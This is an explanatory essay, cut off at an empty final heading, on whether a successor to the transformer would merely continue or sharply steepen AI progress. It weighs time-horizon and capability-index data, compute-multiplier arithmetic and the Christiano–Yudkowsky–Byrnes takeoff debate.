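# Would a new AI architecture change the course of AI progress, or only speed up a pace that is already fast?

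## What counts as a breakthrough, and how fast AI is improving

AI systems that write text and code have improved quickly since the early 2020s. Nearly all of the leading ones use the transformer, a design that a team at Google introduced in 2017. Engineers have since refined it a great deal and trained ever larger versions. Many researchers are looking for a successor, but they disagree about how one would affect the pace of progress. It might help sustain the current pace, as earlier improvements have, add a limited amount of speed, or make progress much faster. Some researchers expect progress to stall without one.

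Several AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans in almost every domain. The faster AI improves, the less time there is to learn how to make such a system safe.

### What "faster" can mean

Suppose that a score for AI capability stands at 100 and its trend is to rise by 10 points a year. Then somebody makes a breakthrough, a single invention that makes new capabilities possible or much cheaper. Here are some things that could happen to the score.

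| Years after the breakthrough | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, no breakthrough | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| One-off gain of 15 points | 115 | 125 | 135 | 145 |
| Steeper slope, 20 points a year | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| New curve (one of many possible) | 60 | 80 | 130 | 230 |

A one-off gain raises AI's level once, and progress then continues at the old rate. AI reaches every later score a year and a half early, but the lead never grows. A steeper slope is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, so the lead grows every year. A new curve is progress by a different method, whose rate cannot be predicted from the old trend. The method in the bottom row looks like a failure for a year but is ahead by the end of the second. Another method might start at 60 and stay there.

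Early results can be misleading. After one year, the one-off gain gives the higher score, 125 against 120, but the steeper slope matters far more in the long run.

A steep trend makes all of this harder to judge. A 15-point jump equals 18 months of ordinary progress if scores rise 10 points a year, but only six months if they rise 30. Because the score would have risen a lot anyway, it is also hard to tell how much of the rise the breakthrough caused. And a fast trend may consist of a series of earlier breakthroughs, in which case a forecast that extends the trend already includes the next one.

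### Architectures and training methods

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical operations, whose settings come from training on examples. Its architecture is how those operations fit together.

The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, reads text one word at a time, in order. Its memory is a fixed-size list of numbers that it updates at every word. Components called gates control how much of the old memory it keeps and how much of the new word it adds. Take the sentence "The keys that Maria left on the table beside the old lamp are gone." To predict "are" rather than "is", the network's memory has to retain the fact that "keys" is plural through the ten words in between. Over several pages, the network tends to lose such facts. Training is also slow, because the network has to finish each word before it can start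 the next.

A transformer uses an operation called attention instead of this kind of running memory. For each word, it computes a weight for every earlier word, then mixes in information from those words in proportion to their weights. This gives the network direct access to "keys", however far back the word is. In training, the network can also process all the words of a passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of multiplications in parallel. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so ten times as much text requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

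A breakthrough need not be a new architecture, though. The most important change in AI in 2024 was the arrival of reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, that September. During training, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the underlying network was still a transformer.

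The next breakthrough could likewise be a new architecture or a new way of training. Many people hope for continual learning, the ability to keep learning lasting knowledge and skills after training has ended. It is an open question whether a new way of training would be enough for that.

### Loss and compute

Researchers need some way to compare one method with another, and the most exact measure they have is loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To compute its loss, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over the text:

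loss = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability of the correct token)

A lower loss means that a model gives the correct token a higher probability. A model that always gives it a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it one tenth has a loss of 2.30. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) point out that the loss has fallen much faster since early 2026.

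Loss falls predictably as compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) rises. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. In the usual form of the law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above a fixed floor, which is the loss due to inherent unpredictability in the text. If that fraction is 20%, the loss above the floor falls from 1.00 to 0.80 to 0.64 as compute rises from 1 to 10 to 100.

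Inventions can be compared by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one's performance. If the old method would need ten times as much, the gain is 10. A lab that adopts the new method then has ten times the effective compute without buying more chips, because effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A gain is scale-dependent if it changes with the amount of compute used. If an invention has a gain of 2 in a small experiment and 10 in a large training run, a lab that tests only at small scale will undervalue it.

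This approach measures a new method's gain by how much compute the old method would have needed to match it. The measure fails when no amount of compute would have been enough, and people who expect a new architecture to change the course of AI progress have inventions of that kind in mind.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss also doesn't directly measure what a model can do, which is what people want to know. Benchmarks, or tests of ability, measure this more directly, but a single benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index included nearly 40 benchmarks when it launched.

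A statistical procedure estimates a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark together, looking for the values that best reproduce all the known results. The expected result of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s expresses how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half marks. Because many models have taken both older and newer benchmarks, the scale can continue after the older ones fill up. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026; since the first reasoning models, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year.

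The index is broad, but its points have no meaning outside it. There is no human score to compare against, and nobody can say whether going from 150 to 160 is a bigger step in practice than going from 160 to 170. A single number also hides uneven abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee shows that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trails it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

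A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models with the highest ECI scores.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time.

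METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs each AI model six times on every task. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

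GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That rate is an average across tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

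The tasks are tidier than most work because they are self-contained and a program can check the result. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task takes a new hire or freelancer two hours but may take someone who knows the code much less. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate jobs.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale are also not always equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When the horizon grows quickly, part of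 that growth may come from this easier range of the scale rather than from an invention.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results. A plausible systematic error in those times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if more skilled people were given METR's harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

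### The pace at the end of 2026

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were barely long enough to measure the most capable models. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It has since added much longer tasks.

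Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on the new tasks with checkable answers. That increase works out to a doubling roughly every 4.2 months, a little slower than 3.6, though the two horizons are hard to compare exactly because the tasks changed.

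Progress is harder to measure where a program cannot check the result. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Ratings for this kind of work have still risen, from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

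Naam (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared horizons at 80% reliability, which he estimated from models' ECI scores, with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use on their own work. His estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Converting ECI scores into hours adds error, and colleagues' requests are often vaguer than METR's tasks. But a gap that size is probably not just an artefact, and it is a good reason not to read 27 hours as three days of an employee's work. Naam also argues that the horizon inside OpenAI has grown more slowly than the forecasts implied, but his evidence covers only June to October 2026, which is a short period for a trend.

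AI is improving very fast, at least on well-specified software tasks, and the faster it improves, the less time a breakthrough of a given size would save. By Cotra's account, the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that pace, an invention that multiplied the horizon by ten overnight and did nothing else would have moved AI ahead by nearly two years. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the same invention would move it ahead by one year.

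A smaller jump might not be visible. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that the current trend would take 13 months to cross it, so a breakthrough worth half a year of progress could have gone undetected. METR's longer tasks should help narrow such intervals. The ECI is already more precise. Its 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is about six points wide, or about five and a half months of progress at the recent rate.

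## The case that a breakthrough only adds speed to a trend already under way

At METR's latest pace, an invention that multiplied the time horizon by ten would move AI ahead by about a year. Some people who follow the field closely think a successor to the transformer would do no more than that. They point out that earlier inventions, including the transformer, produced much of the recent trend, and say a new architecture may simply be the next one.

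Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued for this view in May 2026 in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He thinks that even if AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's) needs a new paradigm, or basic method, that need might cause little delay, and progress after the switch would most likely continue at its earlier rate. He was answering people who think that large language models can never become AGI and conclude that AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm.

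### Breakthroughs already inside the trend

Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots that learn from human feedback in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024. People usually date the current era of AI progress from about 2019. The last two landmarks came after that, so a trend line fitted to the data since 2019 already includes their effects.

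*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the airspeed record as an example from outside AI. The record rose along what looks like a single curve, but it took three or four generations of technology to produce it. Propeller planes improved until they neared their limits, then jets took over, and so on. An engineer who knew only about propellers could have shown correctly that propeller planes would never reach 2,000 km/h, but would have been wrong to conclude that no aircraft could. But the trend eventually stopped. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976 because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

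*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how small and large inventions add up inside AI companies. Every leading company, he wrote, regularly finds many "compute multipliers", his term for what amount to compute-equivalent gains. These are often small (about 1.2×), sometimes medium-sized (about 2×) and occasionally very large (about 10×). Companies typically reinvest the savings and spend more on training than before, which gets them a smarter model.

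Amodei guessed that the efficiency gains came to about 4× a year. Four small improvements of 1.2× and one medium one of 2× would be enough to produce that in a year. The trend could also include an occasional 10× invention. Three years at 4× a year make 64×, so if one 10× invention supplied part of that, all the other improvements together would need to supply only 6.4×, or a little under 1.9× a year. Amodei doesn't say how often 10× inventions come. But if one came about every three years, the 4× trend would already include them, and a forecaster who added the next one to the trend would be counting it twice. An invention would change the forecast only if it were bigger or came sooner than usual.

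Amodei applied this reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a month earlier and said it had trained for about $6 million. He thought that V3 was "on-trend at best". If costs fall about 4× a year, a model as good as the American ones of a year before should cost three to four times less. He estimated, generously in his view, that V3 was worse than those models by a factor of about 2 in compute, so a training cost eight times lower would have been exactly on trend. Many people instead took the low cost as a sign that the economics of AI had changed, and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17% after DeepSeek released its next model, R1.

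Amodei had reasons to play down V3, since DeepSeek competes with Anthropic and he was arguing for export controls on chips. He also wouldn't give the exact cost of the Anthropic model in his comparison. But his method is good, because to tell whether an invention beat the trend, we have to work out what the trend would have delivered by the same date.

One figure in the same essay fits this view less well. Amodei's team estimated in 2020 that algorithms improved about 1.68× a year, and he thought the pace had probably sped up significantly since then. The older estimate leaves out some gains in efficiency, so the two numbers aren't fully comparable. But if most of the difference is real, the trend in algorithms became more than twice as steep within five years, so its slope isn't fixed.

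In *AI Architecture*, the economist Robin Hanson concludes that recent advances fall within the usual range of variation, both in how often new architectures appear and in how "lumpy" their gains are. He takes it as a sign that architecture matters that AI developers have repeatedly started over with new architectures instead of building on old systems. But he suggests that it matters less than hardware, because algorithms as a whole have contributed about as much to AI progress as better hardware has, and architecture is only one part of algorithms. He considers large language models impressive, but says the best new systems of each earlier decade were too.

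That conclusion is hard to check because Hanson gives no measurements of the usual range, and he ends by proposing that somebody build a dataset to supply them. The range must also include the transformer, so another invention of that size could be normal by his standard and still make a large difference to anyone planning for the next few years.

### Why a new method might arrive gradually

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave a reason to expect fairly smooth progress in future, even if past inventions added up to a smooth trend only by luck. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI first. Even that version would transform the world, and people would pay to build it as soon as they could. AGI would then arrive in a world that AI had already changed,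 and would be only a small step up from the next-best system.

Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, though it is slow only compared with the alternative. His definition appears in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's account of a late 2021 debate between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. In a fast takeoff, the economy would skip that stage. Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely, but he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

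Christiano's argument works best where many well-funded teams are searching. If only a handful of people care about a problem, one of them may stumble on an enormous improvement, because nobody has yet found the easy ones. With thousands of people looking, somebody usually finds a crude version early. In the discussions around the debate, Christiano guessed that on problems people care about, roughly 10% of progress comes from big jumps and 90% from fairly smooth improvement. He measured progress on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 100.

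Alexander adds that a leading lab has little commercial reason to risk its budget on a different paradigm while bigger language models keep getting better. If scaling stopped working, he expects that the labs would go through a few months of confusion, try the candidates they "already have lying around", and find one that works. He writes that a new paradigm would most likely start wherever language models stop and continue from there, "going at the same rate".

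Alexander's assumption that a new architecture would start at about the level of the old one is plausible. A lab wouldn't switch to a much worse method, and with several labs competing, one would probably switch before the new method was much better. The claim that progress would then continue at the same rate is harder to justify. It makes sense if growth in compute and research effort sets the pace, and the architecture only has to let those inputs keep producing results. But architectures can differ in how much ability they gain from each tenfold increase in compute, and a new one might gain more or less than the transformer does. "The same rate" is a reasonable default guess, but Alexander doesn't derive it from the properties of any actual candidate.

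Alexander's argument is also in tension with Christiano's. Christiano relies on eager investors who develop every method as soon as it is worth something, while Alexander expects the labs to ignore rival paradigms as long as language models are profitable. If they do, good methods could go undeveloped for years, and the eventual switch would bring a burst of easy improvements rather than a smooth continuation of the trend. Much depends on how seriously the labs are already investigating alternatives, and they keep most of that work secret.

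### The 10% and 40% estimates

Some people accept most of the case for gradual progress but leave more room for surprises. One such estimate comes from a discussion that Eli Tyre began in *Eli's shortform feed* no later than July 2025. Yudkowsky had guessed in a TED talk that superintelligence would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". Tyre thought the difference between zero and one was enormous, because language models already had far broader knowledge than any person and worked much faster. If they were only one insight away from AGI, the first AGI might have both advantages from the start.

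A commenter replying to Tyre, apparently Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubted that the insight would arrive complete. He expected people to first invent a poor version that improved a little on existing methods, and then a somewhat better one. He thought reasoning models were arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of the previous year and a half, and that even they came gradually. OpenAI had a prototype of the technique by November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview. Labs also try new ideas at small scale first, which smooths progress further, but he acknowledged that doing big training runs only periodically can make progress jumpier in some ways.

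He then put roughly 10% on a big algorithmic breakthrough that takes AI from well below "very powerful" to very powerful over a month. He put roughly 40% on a less dramatic scenario, in which very powerful AI emerges while a shift in method less than a year old is making progress substantially faster, perhaps only for a short time. He said he was quite uncertain about the 40%.

If the two cases don't overlap, their probabilities add up to 50%. So someone who believes that progress is usually incremental still saw about an even chance that a recent breakthrough would be speeding up progress just as AI became very powerful. That is very different from Alexander's "same rate". The numbers are one person's guesses, and there is no track record of similar events to check them against, but they show that someone can expect mostly gradual progress and still think a breakthrough has a large chance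 of speeding it up.

Another commenter in Tyre's thread, Buck Shlegeris, thought the transformer was a smaller advance than people remember. He cited an Epoch AI estimate that it accounted for 23% of the algorithmic improvement over the period that began with its publication. Several earlier papers had already used attention within a text. The new result in the Google team's 2017 paper was that a language model could do without the older kind of running memory altogether.

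### How much time a breakthrough saves

The dispute is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that effective compute grows r-fold every year, and that an invention multiplies it once by g. Without the invention, the trend would have taken T years to reach the same level, where r^T = g. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

time saved in years = ln g / ln r

One estimate puts the transformer's efficiency gain at 7.2-fold. If only algorithms were improving, at 2.8-fold a year, the compute needed for a given result would halve every eight months. At that rate, the transformer would save ln 7.2 / ln 2.8 = 1.92 years, or about 23 months.

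But the labs also use more physical compute every year. If that compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, effective compute grows about 11.6-fold, and the same invention saves only 0.81 years, or about 10 months. The table gives the time saved, in months, for this gain and for the three multiplier sizes Amodei described. Its middle column uses his guess of 4× a year.

| One-off gain | Trend of 2.8× a year | Trend of 4× a year | Trend of 11.6× a year |
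|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2× | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 7.2× | 23 | 17 | 10 |
| 10× | 27 | 20 | 11 |

The 2.8× column shows how long researchers would have needed to find the same efficiency in other ways. The 11.6× column shows how much sooner the best models reach a given level, because labs would have kept buying chips in the meantime. The 11.6× column is therefore the relevant one for estimating when AI will reach some dangerous level. On those assumptions, even one of Amodei's rare 10× inventions brings that date forward by less than a year.

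Doubling the slope, so that each year brings what two years used to, would halve every remaining wait. A three-year wait would fall to 18 months, compared with about 26 months under the one-off 7.2-fold gain. For a level of AI ten years away, the one-off gain would save 10 months and the doubled slope would save five years. The one-off gain saves more time only for levels less than about 19 months away. But a doubled slope is a lot to expect from one invention, because effective compute would have to grow by 11.6 × 11.6, or about 135-fold, every year.

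A temporary speed-up, as in the 40% estimate, puts AI ahead of its earlier trend by a fixed amount of time. If progress runs at k times its normal rate for m months and then returns to normal, AI ends up (k − 1) × m months ahead. Doubling the rate for six months puts it six months ahead. Six months at five times the normal rate would bring two and a half years of progress and put AI two years ahead. People who have to react to each new model might find those six months much harder than they would expect from a two-year lead.

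### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula assumes that the invention is an addition to the series of inventions that has been producing the trend. If it is the next one in that series, it saves nothing. For most inventions, the true saving is probably between zero and the figure in the table.

It also assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from MIT FutureTech, presents experimental evidence against this. Most of the innovations it tested had small gains that didn't depend on scale, and together these came to less than 10×. Most of the past decade's improvement in pre-training (the main phase of training, on huge amounts of text) came from innovations whose gains grew with compute.

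An architecture whose gain grows with compute would provide a one-off gain and also slightly speed up the trend afterwards. Suppose the gain is 7.2 today and doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the gain would be about 13.6 after three years, and the time saved under the formula would rise from 10 months to 13.

MIT FutureTech also suggests that some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from more compute. If so, the two parts of the 11.6× aren't independent, and a slowdown in compute growth would also slow progress in algorithms.

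The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given result halves, which are eight months, six months and seven and a half. It argues that these similar figures measure three different things. The first two concern training and are misleading for different reasons. The third concerns the cost of running a model, which has fallen mostly because labs use their best models to train small, cheap ones. If algorithms alone improve by about 1.68× a year, Amodei's older figure, then a 7.2× gain is worth nearly four years of algorithmic progress instead of 23 months, which makes each invention more important relative to the background trend.

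Compute may not keep growing at the present rate either. Vladimir Nesov, also writing in Tyre's thread, expected funding for rapid compute growth to run out between 2027 and 2029 unless AGI came first, and the growth to slow about threefold after 2028 to 2030. If that means a third of the present rate in logarithmic terms, physical compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year and effective compute about 4.5-fold. A 7.2-fold gain would then save about 16 months instead of 10. Nesov also expected algorithmic progress to slow somewhat later, because researchers need compute for their experiments, and that would increase the time saved further. The claim that a breakthrough adds little therefore depends partly on the spending continuing.

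Finally, the formula, like any compute-equivalent gain, cannot measure an ability that the old method would never have reached at any scale. Someone who thinks continual learning is such an ability has no reason to accept any of the figures above.

### Smooth lines, before and after the fact

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky made an objection that applies to every version of this view. Once events have happened, somebody can always find a graph on which they form a straight line. AI has many measures to choose from, including loss, benchmark scores, prices, revenue and time horizons, and each can be plotted on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. So a smooth graph chosen afterwards is weak evidence that breakthroughs don't change the pace. The airspeed record has this problem because Alexander chose it knowing how it had turned out.

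Christiano's answer was to name the graphs beforehand. He argued that if progress is full of breaks, people who bet on smooth trends should lose money to people who don't, and he offered to bet on nearly anything to do with AI, science or technology. The two men had trouble finding questions they disagreed on, partly because both expect trends to continue in a straight line over short periods.

One question on which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano first said less than 4%, and later settled on about 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. This result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence from a single question. It is also better evidence about how fast AI was improving at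 mathematics than about whether it improved in jumps.

Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects cases in which trends continued despite forecasts that they would slow. UN forecasters kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters kept expecting solar power to do the same. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that growth would soon flatten. The next model released didn't fit the prediction. These cases are good reasons not to forecast a change in a trend without knowing what would cause it. But all three forecasts were of a slowdown, so their failure is weak evidence about forecasts of a speed-up.

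Alexander recommends Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands. Under this rule of thumb, a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. Under a simple version of the rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years, and so about a 22% chance of ending sooner.

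However, the rule covers a change in either direction, so on its own it can't show whether the trend will speed up or slow down. The result also depends heavily on when the trend is taken to have started. If the recent acceleration in METR's time horizons counts as the start of a new trend, that trend is at most about a year old, and the same calculation gives a two-in-three chance that it will change again within two years.

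"Only adds speed" also leaves open whether a breakthrough brings a one-time gain or a faster rate of progress. Alexander's "same rate" rules out a faster rate, while the 40% estimate allows one, at least for a while. Amodei's description of reasoning models suggests how progress could speed up temporarily. In early 2025 the labs were still spending little on the new kind of training, and raising the amount from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Progress can be unusually fast until spending on a new method catches up with spending on the old one, after which the easy gains are gone.

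This catching up could go faster next time. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that the labs spent most of them scaling up. For the next paradigm, the computers would already be built, which he gives as a reason to expect little delay. But this also makes a sudden rise more likely. If a new method could go from a small experiment to the largest available computers within months, improvements that took five years last time might take only one, even if the long-run trend afterwards were no steeper than before.

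## The case that a new architecture would start a different, steeper curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's opponent in the 2021 debate, long expected AI to arrive in one sudden, local jump. In the scenario he and others used to discuss, a small team builds a program that needs very little computing power, a "brain in a box in a basement". The program is unimpressive at first, but it improves its own code, which makes it better at improving the code further. Within days, weeks or perhaps months it becomes a superintelligence, in a world that looks much like today's and where no one has prepared for it. Most AI safety researchers stopped taking this scenario seriously after large companies built language models at enormous expense and the models improved fairly smoothly.

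Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects superintelligence to come from a different paradigm, "brain-like AGI", which would learn in roughly the way a human brain does. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) estimates that more than 95% of the people in AI alignment, safety and governance instead see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks the jump to superintelligence would be sudden even if the AI never improved its own code.

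### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns from experience. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet with this one design, humans invented farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with survival on the African savannah.

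Nobody knows how the cortex works, and neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do. Byrnes argues that if one of these theories were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into a simulation that does everything a cortex can do, including founding companies and inventing new sciences. Since nobody has done this, he concludes that an important learning algorithm, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", must still be undiscovered. He thinks language models lack this algorithm and their developers compensate with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

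Such an algorithm would eliminate a lot of the development work that forecasters expect. To make a language model good at running a restaurant, for example, a company might collect records from many restaurants and build a simulated one for the model to practice in. Some forecasters expect AI to take over this kind of work, but Byrnes expects it to become unnecessary, because a person who wants to run a restaurant can figure out how, and an AI with the same ability could too.

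The obvious objection from Christiano's side is that with so much money at stake, somebody would have found the algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear in a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier, but he lists exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also argues that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick answer. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open despite a $1 million prize when he wrote, more than 160 years after it was proposed.

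The brain is strong evidence that a different learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple. A genome can encode dozens of separate tricks, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce them.

### Different curves and very little compute

The previous section's estimates of how much time a breakthrough saves all measure the new method in units of the old method's compute. Byrnes thinks this is a mistake for a new paradigm, because a scaling law describes one particular method. A 2020 study of scaling laws found that the loss of LSTMs and transformers followed different curves as the networks grew. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap between them also widens with scale. An algorithm that differs from both could have almost any curve, including a worse one, so this argument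 removes a reason to expect continuity without giving a reason to expect a jump.

That reason comes from Byrnes's estimate of how much compute the new method needs. He guesses that AI with human ability and human speed could run on about one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, and that one such chip could also train it from scratch. He also says the training would take a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²² operations.

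These figures fit together only loosely. A good gaming GPU does very roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, and at that speed the training would take about six years. Byrnes says it might take many months on one chip, but that researchers would use something like ten H100s, a type of data-centre chip, and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s at full speed do about 10¹⁶ operations a second and would take 23 days, which is roughly consistent with his estimate. The training run would cost about $13,000, based on one commenter's estimate that 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly what a human brain might do in a lifetime, cost $200,000 in 2025.

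The estimate rests on opinions about what the brain computes, which the essay doesn't defend. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that matching human learning would probably take more compute than today's largest models use. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles, but the teenager already has nearly two decades of practice at seeing and moving, plus whatever evolution supplied. As evidence that prior knowledge matters, the paper cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers disguised objects such as ladders and enemies in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise them. People normally finished the game in less than two minutes, but took more than 20 with the disguises.

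In the comments, Byrnes replied that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He also pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind are about as capable as anyone else, although sight and hearing supply nearly all the data that reaches the brain. That is a good answer to the claim that abundant sensory data explains human intelligence, but it doesn't show how many operations the brain performs, and his estimate depends on that number.

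### From "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence

Byrnes expects that once a brain-like method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models reach superintelligence. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit for the calendar time. His lower limit is zero, because a single training run might take the method from irrelevance to superintelligence within a week.

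In his view, language models become useful quickly because they imitate text that already contains human knowledge, but imitation has a natural ceiling near what people know. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing, as the Go program AlphaZero did. Most of the difficulty would therefore come early, before the system could do anything that language models can't. If it could reach human understanding by itself, a little more work and training should take it further.

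Developers could also easily improve a human-level system by giving it more artificial neurons, running it faster, or running many copies that share what they learn. Christiano's argument implies that they would make these improvements earlier, to compensate for whatever the system still did badly, so progress would stay smooth. Byrnes answers that smooth progress requires a bottleneck that lets the method do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. He adds that researchers who got stuck could look for hints in some 100,000 papers about the details of the brain.

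Byrnes explains why this doesn't require self-improvement with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect language models to improve explosively usually think recalcitrance will rise, but that effort will rise even faster as AI takes over the research. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will drop sharply when the paradigm changes. Progress would then speed up even if effort stayed the same. Self-improvement could speed progress up further, but would only shorten a period that would already be short.

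Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away. He expects it to remain a niche subject with little commercial use until shortly before the jump, and superintelligence might well arrive before anyone has released a product based on it. The new method would be far less capable than language models for years and then quickly surpass them.

### The premise and the conclusion

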